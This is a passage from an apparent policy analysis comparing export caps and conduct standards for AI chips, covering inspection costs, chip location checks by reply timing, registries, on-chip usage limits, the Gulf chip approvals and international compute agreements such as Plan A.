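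The remote-access rule has made large rentals possible violations, so data centre operators now have a reason not to look closely at who their customers are. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business as delayed or cancelled, which is a rough measure of what operators could earn by not checking.

The rule will also push some demand to the black market, because a Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia will pay more for chips in Shanghai. The size of this shift depends on how easily smugglers can expand, and every estimate of their trade so far covers only the period before the rule took effect.

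## What does it take to check compliance with each?

Under the remote-access rule, a data centre in Malaysia must find out who really owns the companies that rent its chips. BIS has very few people to check whether it does. Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), testimony to Congress by the agency's head, reports 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad, who also have to watch buyers of every other product BIS controls. A cap would give them less to check than a conduct standard, though the difference is smaller than it first appears.

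### What an inspector has to find out

To check a cap, officials add up sales, confirm that the chips went where the seller said, and look for undeclared chips. Checking a conduct standard requires most of the same work, because a building's security doesn't protect chips that have been moved out of it. Officials must also inspect that security, identify remote users, and learn what those users are computing.

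| Question | Needed for a cap? | Needed for a conduct standard? | How fast the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips did the seller ship? | Yes | Only to know which sites to visit | With each shipment |
| Are the chips where they should be? | Yes | Yes | Over weeks |
| Does anyone hold undeclared chips? | Yes | Yes | Over weeks |
| Are the guards and locks good enough? | No | Yes | Over months |
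| Who is using the chips? | No | Yes | Within minutes |
| What are they computing? | No | Yes | Within minutes |

The H200 rule has the easiest cap to check. It compares Nvidia's shipments to China with its shipments to American customers, so BIS can do much of the checking from Nvidia's books. A country cap is harder to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips pass through server makers such as Dell, then a few large distributors, then many small resellers around the world. Nvidia isn't liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Nvidia's own figures can also be wrong. For example, it missed 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through partners.

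Licence applications and export filings show BIS how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are in the building today. BIS requires inventory logs from its validated data centres, but most other buyers don't have to keep any.

### Some rules are cheaper to check than others

In a footnote, Weitzman gave the example of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby streams. The pollution that seeps into the ground is hard to measure, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. A government can't tax pollution it can't measure, so it does better to require the equipment.

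The harm a chip does is even harder to measure than seepage, and this difficulty favours rules about equipment such as locks, cameras and tracking software. But a conduct standard also requires staff to screen customers every day, which an inspector can't confirm by examining equipment.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that governments often limit quantities, even when economists would prefer a tax, because violations cost less to detect. Their example is a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Any passer-by can see that a shop is open and call the police. If the government taxed Sunday sales more heavily instead, the shop could record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through its accounts to catch it.

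In this model, an enforcer gains something from each conviction, such as a promotion, and pursues a case only if the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a conviction is worth $50,000 to the enforcer and proving a case costs $20,000. If the violation is in plain sight, the enforcer pursues it. If finding it costs another $40,000, nobody investigates, and everyone breaks the rule. Although the tax would be the better policy if someone enforced it, the crude limit is better when nobody collects the tax.

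A data centre can hide its customers, much as a seller can record a sale on the wrong day, so the argument seems to favour a quantity rule over a conduct standard. But the quantity rule in the model is a complete ban, and a cap above zero loses much of the ban's advantage. When BIS refused all H200 sales to China, any H200 seen in Shanghai was evidence of a violation. Now that Nvidia has legally sold some there, seeing one proves nothing unless someone can check its serial number against a licence.

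### Telling a weapons laboratory from a hospital

Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. Political scientists who compared 24 military technologies found that two properties affect whether governments can agree on limits, namely how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely the technology is used. Wide use matters because inspectors will also see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

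Heavy guns and armour distinguished battleships from civilian ships, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them without inspections. Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to limit because many ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons, and American officials feared that letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft would reveal too much. The two governments never agreed on a ban. Governments reached almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart, and some researchers expect military AI to be one of them.

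AI chips have both properties. A hospital's H100 is identical to a weapons designer's, and a data centre may hold the files of banks, hospitals and government offices. An inspector enforcing a cap can ignore all this, because checking serial numbers doesn't expose a bank's accounts. But the cap also limits the hospital's chips. An inspector enforcing a conduct standard has to look much more closely at how chips are used, and the data centre's customers have good reasons to object.

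The researchers suggest that governments should limit harmful actions with AI rather than the capability itself, since outsiders can often observe an action's effects. But governments would then respond only after the damage is done. The researchers' pessimism about checking capability also applies less to a commercial data centre than to a rival army, because a company that wants American chips may accept inspections that an army would refuse.

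### How many inspectors would it take?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a foreign buyer is using goods as promised. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these checks as a critical element of the bureau's work. The table estimates the work for 500 data centres, using invented but plausible times and assuming an inspector works 200 days a year.

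| Inspector-days | Count the chips | Count the chips and check conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Travel, records and report | 3 | 3 |
| Checking a sample of chips | 2 | 2 |
| Guards, locks and network security | – | 3 |
| Tracing who owns the customers | – | 6 |
| Reading usage logs | – | 6 |
| **Total per visit** | **5** | **20** |
| One visit a year to 500 sites | 2,500 days (13 inspectors) | 10,000 days (50 inspectors) |
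| Four visits a year to 500 sites | 10,000 days (50 inspectors) | 40,000 days (200 inspectors) |

An annual count would occupy half of the 25 officials BIS has abroad, and an annual check of conduct would need twice as many officials as BIS has there.

Conduct standards also need more frequent checks than quantity caps. A smuggled chip is usually still missing when the inspector comes back, but a barred customer can log out before a visit and return after it. Suppose a data centre breaks the rules on 11% of days, the share of time that American factories exceeded their pollution limits in the study Heyes cites. The chance that at least one surprise visit falls on such a day is 11% with one visit a year, 37% with four and 75% with twelve. Usage logs help because they cover the days between visits, but only if the operator hasn't altered them.

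These figures cover only the sites that BIS knows about. If officials also followed up 200 tips a year about hidden chips, at 10 days each, they would need another 2,000 days under either instrument. The standard would then take 2.7 times as much work as the cap with annual visits, instead of four times as much. Avellar and Grunewald warn against neglecting the search for hidden chips. International nuclear inspectors once concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

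BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions in 2027, including 65 officials abroad. The request, which comes to $450 million for the whole agency, would also pay for 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Visiting all 500 sites once a year to check conduct would take 50 of the 65 officials, leaving 15 for everything else.

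Kessler told Congress that the unit had more cases than it could handle and ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan.

Private auditors could do some of the checking, as they do with company accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit them, which it doesn't do now. But if data centres chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to overlook violations.

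### Ways to check where chips are and who uses them

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks that governments could introduce within about a year. The table lists the main ones.

| Check | What it helps to establish | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | Established | High |
| Live video inspection | Location | Relatively established | Medium |
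| Asking owners to return random chips | Location | New | High |
| Timing a chip's replies to a server | Location | New | High |
| Detailed identity checks on customers | User | Established | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with a customer's business | Use | Relatively established | Low |
| Auditing how much computing power customers rent | Use | New | Medium |

The three checks rated high all establish a chip's location, which is what a cap needs most. No check on users or uses is rated above medium. The ratings are two researchers' judgement rather than test results, but the pattern makes sense because a chip is in one place at a time, while a customer can hide behind a chain of companies.

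#### Looking at the chips

Even on-site inspections can fail. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on as well as read their labels. A working chip can confirm its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

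Video inspections are cheaper, but a data centre could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. An auditor can make this harder by unexpectedly asking staff to do something specific, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

A more unusual idea is to ask an owner to send particular chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to fetch a chip from another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips regularly, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of the advanced Nvidia chips each year.

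Return requests would work well against large-scale smuggling. Aarne and Petrie use a simple formula for tests on random samples of finished chips, and it applies here too. If officials request a random share p of all chips, and n chips are missing, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a country has 50,000 chips and smugglers have taken 1,000. If officials ask to inspect 150 chips, or 0.3%, they have a 95% chance of catching the smuggling. If only 100 chips are missing, the chance falls to 26%. A cap usually exists to keep large numbers of chips from going missing, so a small sample can detect the violations that matter most.

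The same arithmetic works badly for conduct standards. If one barred customer among 2,000 is building a weapon, an auditor who checks 150 customers at random has only a 7.5% chance of picking that one.

#### Timing the replies

Officials can also estimate where a chip is from how long it takes to reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could easily reply fast enough to show it was close to a server in Singapore. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply.

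Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have already built a basic version for the H100, and estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is a tenth of BIS's 2026 enforcement budget, and the cost wouldn't rise much with each new data centre.

An owner can slow down a reply to hide where a chip is, but that makes the chip look further away, which should raise suspicion. Faster private fibre is a greater problem, because it could make a chip look closer than it is if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds. A hacker who took over one of the trusted servers could falsify its timings. Chips can't reply while they are in a crate or a warehouse, so smugglers could take them before anyone switches them on.

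Location checks need a chip registry, a central list of serial numbers, owners and registered sites. Without one, BIS wouldn't notice that a chip had never responded to a check. A registry would also let officials cross-check different companies' records and add up a country's total to compare it with a cap. Foreign governments and resellers would have to report resales, and some would probably refuse.

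### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some way to check where exported advanced chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

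Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said the company's staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff didn't put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but the company had already confirmed that it was developing location technology based on reply times.

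Spy allegations involving Nvidia made tighter chip laws more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the Chip Security Act's sponsors the last approval they needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress hasn't yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

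As drafted, the bill would let companies use facility inspections, written statements or reply-time checks, so it could turn out to be strict or lenient. If the Commerce Department accepts written statements, the law will add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge.

The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the same package, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China and several other countries chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. The ban is a cap of zero, which is the easiest kind of cap to check.

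Nvidia has also acted on its own. It already offered customers Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors, and on 30 November it said that "neocloud" customers outside the United States would have to use it. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software can support audits by the American government. The requirement doesn't seem to cover a university or a bank that buys its own chips, and someone who bought chips from a smuggler won't install the software.

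None of these measures would detect the practice that prompted the remote-access rule. A chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents in violation of the rule would pass every location check, because the chip is where it should be.

### Finding out who is using the chips, and for what

Sellers and cloud companies already collect basic information about their customers, such as addresses and financial statements. For riskier customers, Avellar and Grunewald propose also collecting the names of owners and directors and checking them with commercial services that trace links between companies. These services are only as accurate as their data, and a buyer that passes the check before a sale can get new owners afterwards.

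Cloud companies also know how much computing power each customer uses, because they bill for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of billing records as ready today. An auditor can use those records to estimate how many operations a customer performed. A customer who rents 760 H100s, the remote-access rule's threshold, for 90 days and runs them at 40% of top speed can perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of what GPT-4 took to train.

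If the customer rented that much from each of ten unrelated companies, the total would be more than twice GPT-4's, and no company could see this from its own records. Providers would have to share information to catch it, as banks do to detect fraud.

It is harder to tell what a customer is computing. Software can recognise AI training from a machine's power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it was right 95% of the time. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Even without disguises, 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if few jobs broke the rules. If 100 of 10,000 jobs broke the rules and the software judged 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so about five in six investigations would concern innocent customers.

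The remote-access rule needs an even finer distinction, because it exempts recommender systems, and training one is also AI training. An inspector would probably have to see the customer's code or data to be sure what was being trained, and most customers would not want to share either.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could limit their own use. One design gives each chip an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner gets a new licence. This would cap the number of operations instead of the number of chips, and a government could make each renewal depend on the owner's conduct.

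The extra circuitry would be small. In a proposal that Ansari describes, each chip would have 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks would be spread across the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but each would be physically exposed. Another design puts a single security processor in a tamper-proof case around the chip. That processor would be easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it.

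The quickest option would be to use the activity counters that H100s already have. But engineers built those counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to change them. They might be good enough for a cooperative cloud company but not for a government that wants to cheat.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure limits, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The millions of chips already sold would not have these limits, and by then the United States and its allies may have less control over who makes AI chips. For the next few years, governments will have to check conduct mostly with people and paperwork.

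### More people to police

The amount of checking will also grow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the think tank RAND, models what happens after a leading developer demonstrates a dangerous ability. Copying the ability becomes cheaper as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads, so more groups find it worth the cost and the government has more of them to stop. Enforcement fails when this burden exceeds what the government can sustain.

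An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train and ten hostile groups would pay that much. Every nine months, the cost halves and the number of groups willing to pay it doubles. Three years later, the model costs $62.5 million and 160 groups would pay for it. If policing each group costs $2 million a year, the annual bill rises from $20 million to $320 million, more than BIS has requested for its entire enforcement unit.

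Export controls make the model more expensive to copy. If they double the cost, the number of groups reaches 160 nine months later than it otherwise would. Sytsma therefore concludes that such controls can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but may not contain it permanently. Containment won't inevitably fail, because failure requires several conditions at once, and policy can influence most of them.

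Sytsma recommends enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of groups rises. In Sytsma's example, a system that cost $10 million a year plus $100,000 for each group would cost only $26 million after three years. Checks based on reply times come close to this because the same servers can check many chips, but visits by inspectors do not.

A cap makes a model more expensive to copy by making chips scarce, but it has to tighten as training methods improve, and a tighter cap is harder to check. After three years of the same progress, a cap of 50,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,100, and 3,100 chips are much easier to hide in a warehouse or spread across small orders.

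A conduct standard can in principle last longer than a quantity cap, because it applies no matter how many chips an operator has. But each new data centre and customer gives inspectors more to check, and they will also need to check small operators that once had too little computing power to matter. Unless software does most of the routine checks, inspectors will fall further behind each year.

Sytsma would use the time gained from controls to prepare for their failure. Even when many people can get a dangerous model, they may still need other things to do harm with it, such as laboratory supplies for a biological weapon. Governments may be able to control those things for longer than they can control the chips.

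## When should caps and standards be combined?

Some computing power gets past caps, and conduct standards depend on checks that inspectors often can't make. A government can use both, so that one still offers some protection when the other fails, but the second instrument has to add enough protection to justify its cost.

### Licences with a price above and below

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined a quantity limit on pollution with two prices, an early way of using one instrument to make up for the weaknesses of another. As Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) explain in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, the regulator issues a fixed number of tradable licences. A firm that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a penalty on each extra unit, and a firm that pollutes less receives a smaller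 subsidy for each unused licence. No firm would sell a licence for less than the subsidy or buy one for more than the penalty, so the price stays between the two.

In the earlier chip example, damage rises fast and the best cap is 30,000. The government could issue 30,000 licences, charge $26,000 for each chip beyond them, and pay $14,000 for each unused licence. If chips turn out to be worth $10,000 more than expected, buyers take 4,000 extra chips and pay the charge. If chips are worth $10,000 less, buyers hand back 4,000 licences. Both volumes are ideal, the same as under Kaplow and Shavell's rising tax.

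The scheme works perfectly here only because demand has two possible values. If chips were worth $5,000 more than expected, a licence would cost $25,000, which is less than the charge, so sales would stay at 30,000 when 32,000 would be ideal. Roberts and Spence proposed issuing several types of licence with different prices, so that the price follows the damage curve in smaller steps. With enough steps, the scheme would match the rising tax at any level of demand. Trading also means every buyer faces the same price for its next chip, even when buyers differ greatly in size.

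According to Kennedy and colleagues, the main drawback is that the regulator generally can't work out the best penalty and subsidy without knowing how costs vary among the actual firms. BIS doesn't have that information about foreign chip buyers. An American government is also unlikely to pay a foreign company $14,000 for not buying a chip. Combining a cap with a conduct standard is more practical.

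### Both instruments in the model

In the model of caps and standards, suppose the government applies the standard and also sets a cap of Q chips, low enough to restrict sales whatever demand turns out to be. The expected gain is

(a − c − δh)Q − (b + kh²)Q²/2,

which is largest when Q = (a − c − δh)/(b + kh²). If damage rises slowly (k = 1) and residual exposure (h) is about 0.61, the standard and the cap are equally good alone, and each yields 16 units, or $400 million. Together they yield about 22 units, or $550 million, with a cap of about 28,000 chips. The standard makes it safe to raise the cap from 20,000, and the cap holds back chips that would do more harm than they are worth.

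The result is different when the standard works well. At h = 0.3, the standard alone yields 33.3 units. Fixing sales at 38,500 chips, the number that looks best in advance, lowers the yield to 32.4 because volume can no longer respond to demand. A cap, however, lets buyers take fewer chips when demand is weak. A cap of 47,700, slightly above expected sales of 45,000, limits sales only in a boom and raises the yield to 33.9 units.

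The table shows the best combination for several values of h, when damage rises slowly. The best cap without a standard yields $400 million.

| Residual exposure (h) | Standard alone | Standard and cap | Best cap to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $930 million | $934 million | 51,000 chips |
| 0.3 | $832 million | $846 million | 47,700 chips |
| 0.4 | $713 million | $748 million | 44,000 chips |
| 0.6 | $410 million | $559 million | 28,700 chips |
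| 0.8 | $23 million | $417 million | 22,600 chips |

A mediocre standard is therefore much more useful alongside a cap than as a replacement for one. It has to remove at least 39% of the exposure to replace the cap, but only about 17% to be worth adding to it. If damage rises fast (k = 4), these thresholds become 59% and 12%.

These gains do not account for the work of inspection. Inspectors who check conduct already count the chips, so adding a cap to a standard takes little extra work. Adding a standard to a cap raises the work per visit from 5 inspector-days to 20, by the earlier estimate.

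### A cap that rises as security is proved

A government that doesn't yet know how good a buyer's security is can start with a small allowance and raise it as it gets evidence of good security. The Diffusion Rule applied the same idea in a single step by giving trusted companies larger allowances. In the table, proof that h had fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 would justify raising the cap from 22,600 chips to 44,000.

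The promise of more chips also gives the buyer a reason to follow the rules. Suppose a company receives 5,000 chips and could sell them to smugglers at a premium of $26,500 each, or $132.5 million in total. If it expects to earn $5,000 a chip on another 40,000 chips later, following the rules is worth $200 million, so it should keep the first batch. This incentive disappears after the last increase, so officials still need inspections and penalties then.

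#### The Gulf agreements

The United States has tried something similar in the Persian Gulf. G42, a state-run AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Saudi Arabia's Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In November 2025, American officials approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for each company, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each allowance had a TPP of 2.1 billion, more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country.

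The approvals combined a cap with a standard, requiring both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS said it would monitor compliance (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). But the announcement didn't specify the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. Unless they are published, other buyers can't tell what security would earn them a similar allowance.

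Deliveries were slow. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42.

BIS then stopped requiring licences for G42's AI chips, which removed the cap. A July 2026 rule moved the UAE into the group of countries that get the most favourable treatment. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating there, including Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS has to approve each recipient by name, according to the law firm alert *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026), which corrects press reports that the exemption covers the whole country.

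The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave several reasons for upgrading the UAE's export control status, including the country's commitments to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS (2026) also mentioned the UAE's promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure, which does not make chips in Abu Dhabi safer.

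Just Security objected that the security conditions and the limits on Chinese remote access were attached to the licences, so they ended when the licences did. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the change inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen security. The objection about remote access has been weaker since November, because BIS's new rule on remote access also covers data centres in the UAE, but the rule doesn't restore the other conditions.

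The timing is harder to defend. The cap rose when G42 had received only a first batch and had had little chance to show that its security worked.

A cap that rises with proof of compliance needs inspectors who can judge that proof quickly, because delay is also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late would cost a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A site that size holds about 35,000 GB300s, so the delay would cost over $14,000 a chip, nearly three times the compliance cost in the model.

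### A standard with a cap as backstop

A government that trusts its standard can still add a cap so high that it matters only if something goes wrong. The cap protects against misjudging how well the standard works. When damage rose fast, doubt about whether h was 0.2 or 0.6 cut the standard's expected yield from $203 million to about $33 million. With a 25,000-chip cap added, the same doubt cut the expected yield only from $512 million to $462 million.

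A cap this tight would restrict sales all the time, not just act as a backstop. Where damage rises slowly, a loose cap is cheaper insurance. If officials believe h is 0.4 and add a cap of 44,000 to the standard, but h is really 0.8, the combination yields about $211 million, compared with $23 million for the standard alone.

BIS's remote-access rule does almost the reverse. It leaves small rentals alone and has officials examine the large ones. A cap on the total computing power that all data centres could rent to the customers the rule covers would add a backstop, and would also catch many small deals that add up to a large one.

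### Tradable permits weighted by risk

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a market in which safer developers need fewer permits. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing. Random audits with escalating penalties would deter cheating. The proposal is modeled on the European Union's carbon market, which issued too many permits at first. The emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%.

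A cap that requires less than a full permit for each well-guarded chip comes close to a limit on total expected harm, the rule that leaves firms the most profit in Helfand's comparison. Suppose a permit costs $20,000 and a well-guarded chip needs only 0.3 of one. Guarding a chip then saves its owner $14,000 in permits and costs $5,000, so owners choose to do it.

But the permit scheme also makes a false safety certificate more valuable. A buyer with one saves $5,000 a chip under the plain standard by skipping the guards, and would save another $14,000 a chip in permits under the permit scheme. Christoph also expects developers to split up training runs to stay below the threshold.

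Trading can make matters worse if permits limit the wrong quantity. Montero points out that when firms trade permits for a plant's maximum possible emissions, actual emissions can be higher than under an ordinary standard. Chip permits have the same weakness if owners of idle chips sell their permits to someone who runs chips day and night. Trading could also let one company collect enough permits to train a dangerous model, even though the total stays within the cap. Where danger depends on a threshold, regulators would need to limit how many permits each buyer may hold.

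### International limits

American export rules can't limit the chips that China makes for itself, so several groups have proposed limits on what all countries produce or use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for a treaty that would postpone the development of AI far more capable than people, potentially for decades. Belfield (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside an international agency to monitor national rules.

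*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines production quotas, a global chip registry, customer checks and chips that stop after a set number of operations. A panel of experts would revise the limit as training methods improved. The authors expect tests of AI models to help show the panel when developers can reach the same ability with less computing power.

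#### Plan A

The most detailed permit proposal is Plan A, from Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Governments cap the total production of computing power and robots and auction tradable permits to companies. The public receives the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

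Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that this permit system is equivalent to taxing computing hardware and robots and paying everyone a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies have to buy them before they build anything. A production cap also has an advantage over export caps, because smuggling a chip across a border doesn't increase the world total.

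Plan A adds conduct rules to the cap. AI developers work in monitored facilities called "whitesites", where foreign auditors can see their work, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, estimates that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the agreement collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy computing power that the other had built under it.

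#### Verifying the limits

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and divide their enforcement into controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if dangerous models come to need fewer chips. Inspectors can cut the power to a known facility. Governments could track, or even halt, the production of advanced chips and their memory because few companies make them.

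Hidden chips are harder to find when a violation requires fewer of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5%.

Even the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. If those were H100s in one place, they could match the estimated training run of Mythos 5 in two months. But the owner would need to spread them over more than 30 sites to keep each one below the size that satellites reliably detect, and training one model across those sites would be slow. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replies to this worry that a secret project would be hard to hide.

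Ordinary computers are another possible gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could do that in secret today. Plan A would extend the permit system to consumer hardware if its production were on course to roughly double.

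The political objections are more serious. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the two governments really agree only on transparency, which leaves the limits to bargaining power. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and asks why the American government wouldn't take over the AI companies instead. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, but the plan still can't be carried out unless both rival governments want it.

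### Choosing for a particular buyer

An export official needs an answer for one buyer at a time. The argument so far suggests four steps:

1. Judge how much danger each further chip adds in this buyer's hands, and whether later chips add more than earlier ones.
2. Estimate how many of the refused chips the buyer would replace from elsewhere, and count only the rest as a benefit of the cap.
3. Estimate how much of the harm a standard would remove, weighting cheats by the danger of their chips and not by their number.
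4. Add the cost of checking, including the search for hidden chips.

In the model with slowly rising damage, a cap alone is best if the standard removes less than about 17% of the exposure, and combining the two is best if it removes between 17% and about 70%. Above that, the standard provides nearly all the protection and the cap can be loose. If damage rises fast, a tight cap remains useful even when the standard removes more of the exposure. These thresholds come from invented numbers, so a government would have to work out its own.

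The table applies the steps to three buyers.

| | American cloud company in Japan | New data-centre company in Malaysia | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely damage curve | Nearly flat, since most chips serve ordinary customers | Rising, because diverted or rented chips could add to one large cluster | Steep near the size needed for a leading model, with some military danger from the first chips |
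| Substitutes | Can build in another country | Few for the company, but its customers can rent elsewhere | Huawei, smugglers and rented chips, all limited for now |
| Evasion | Low reward and a lot to lose | High resale premium and few assets to lose | Strong motive, and false declarations are hard to disprove |
| Monitoring cost | Low, with good records and American legal reach | High for each chip, because the company is small and has no record | Very high, because American inspectors have little access |

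The American cloud company should face a conduct standard, with at most a loose cap. Refusing it chips would mostly move the data centre to another country, and a year's delay could cost over $14,000 a chip. If audits found that the company couldn't identify the real users of a large share of its chips, the standard would remove much less harm than officials thought, and the company would need a tight cap until it could identify them.

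**The Malaysian company** should face both a cap and a conduct standard, with a cap that starts small and grows. Suppose it receives 5,000 chips and sells 250 to smugglers. If officials ask it to produce 60 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Four full inspections a year would take 80 inspector-days, or two-fifths of one official's time. That is a lot for 5,000 chips but less of a burden as the site grows. A year of confirmed location checks and usage logs would justify relying mainly on the standard, while missing chips would justify cutting the cap to zero.

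Chinese companies should face a cap, close to zero for the fastest chips. Officials can't confirm that a conduct standard in China removes even 17% of the exposure, so such a standard is of little use there. The same applies to these companies' foreign subsidiaries. Mondaq (2026) reports BIS guidance from May that a company needs a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country, even if it operates in Singapore or Malaysia.

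Plentiful Chinese chips would reverse this choice. In the earlier example, a chip did $16,000 of harm and earned Nvidia $10,000. Refusing to sell such chips is worthwhile only if China would replace fewer than three in eight of them with equally powerful ones. Huawei's shortage of memory chips probably keeps the replacement rate below that level for now.
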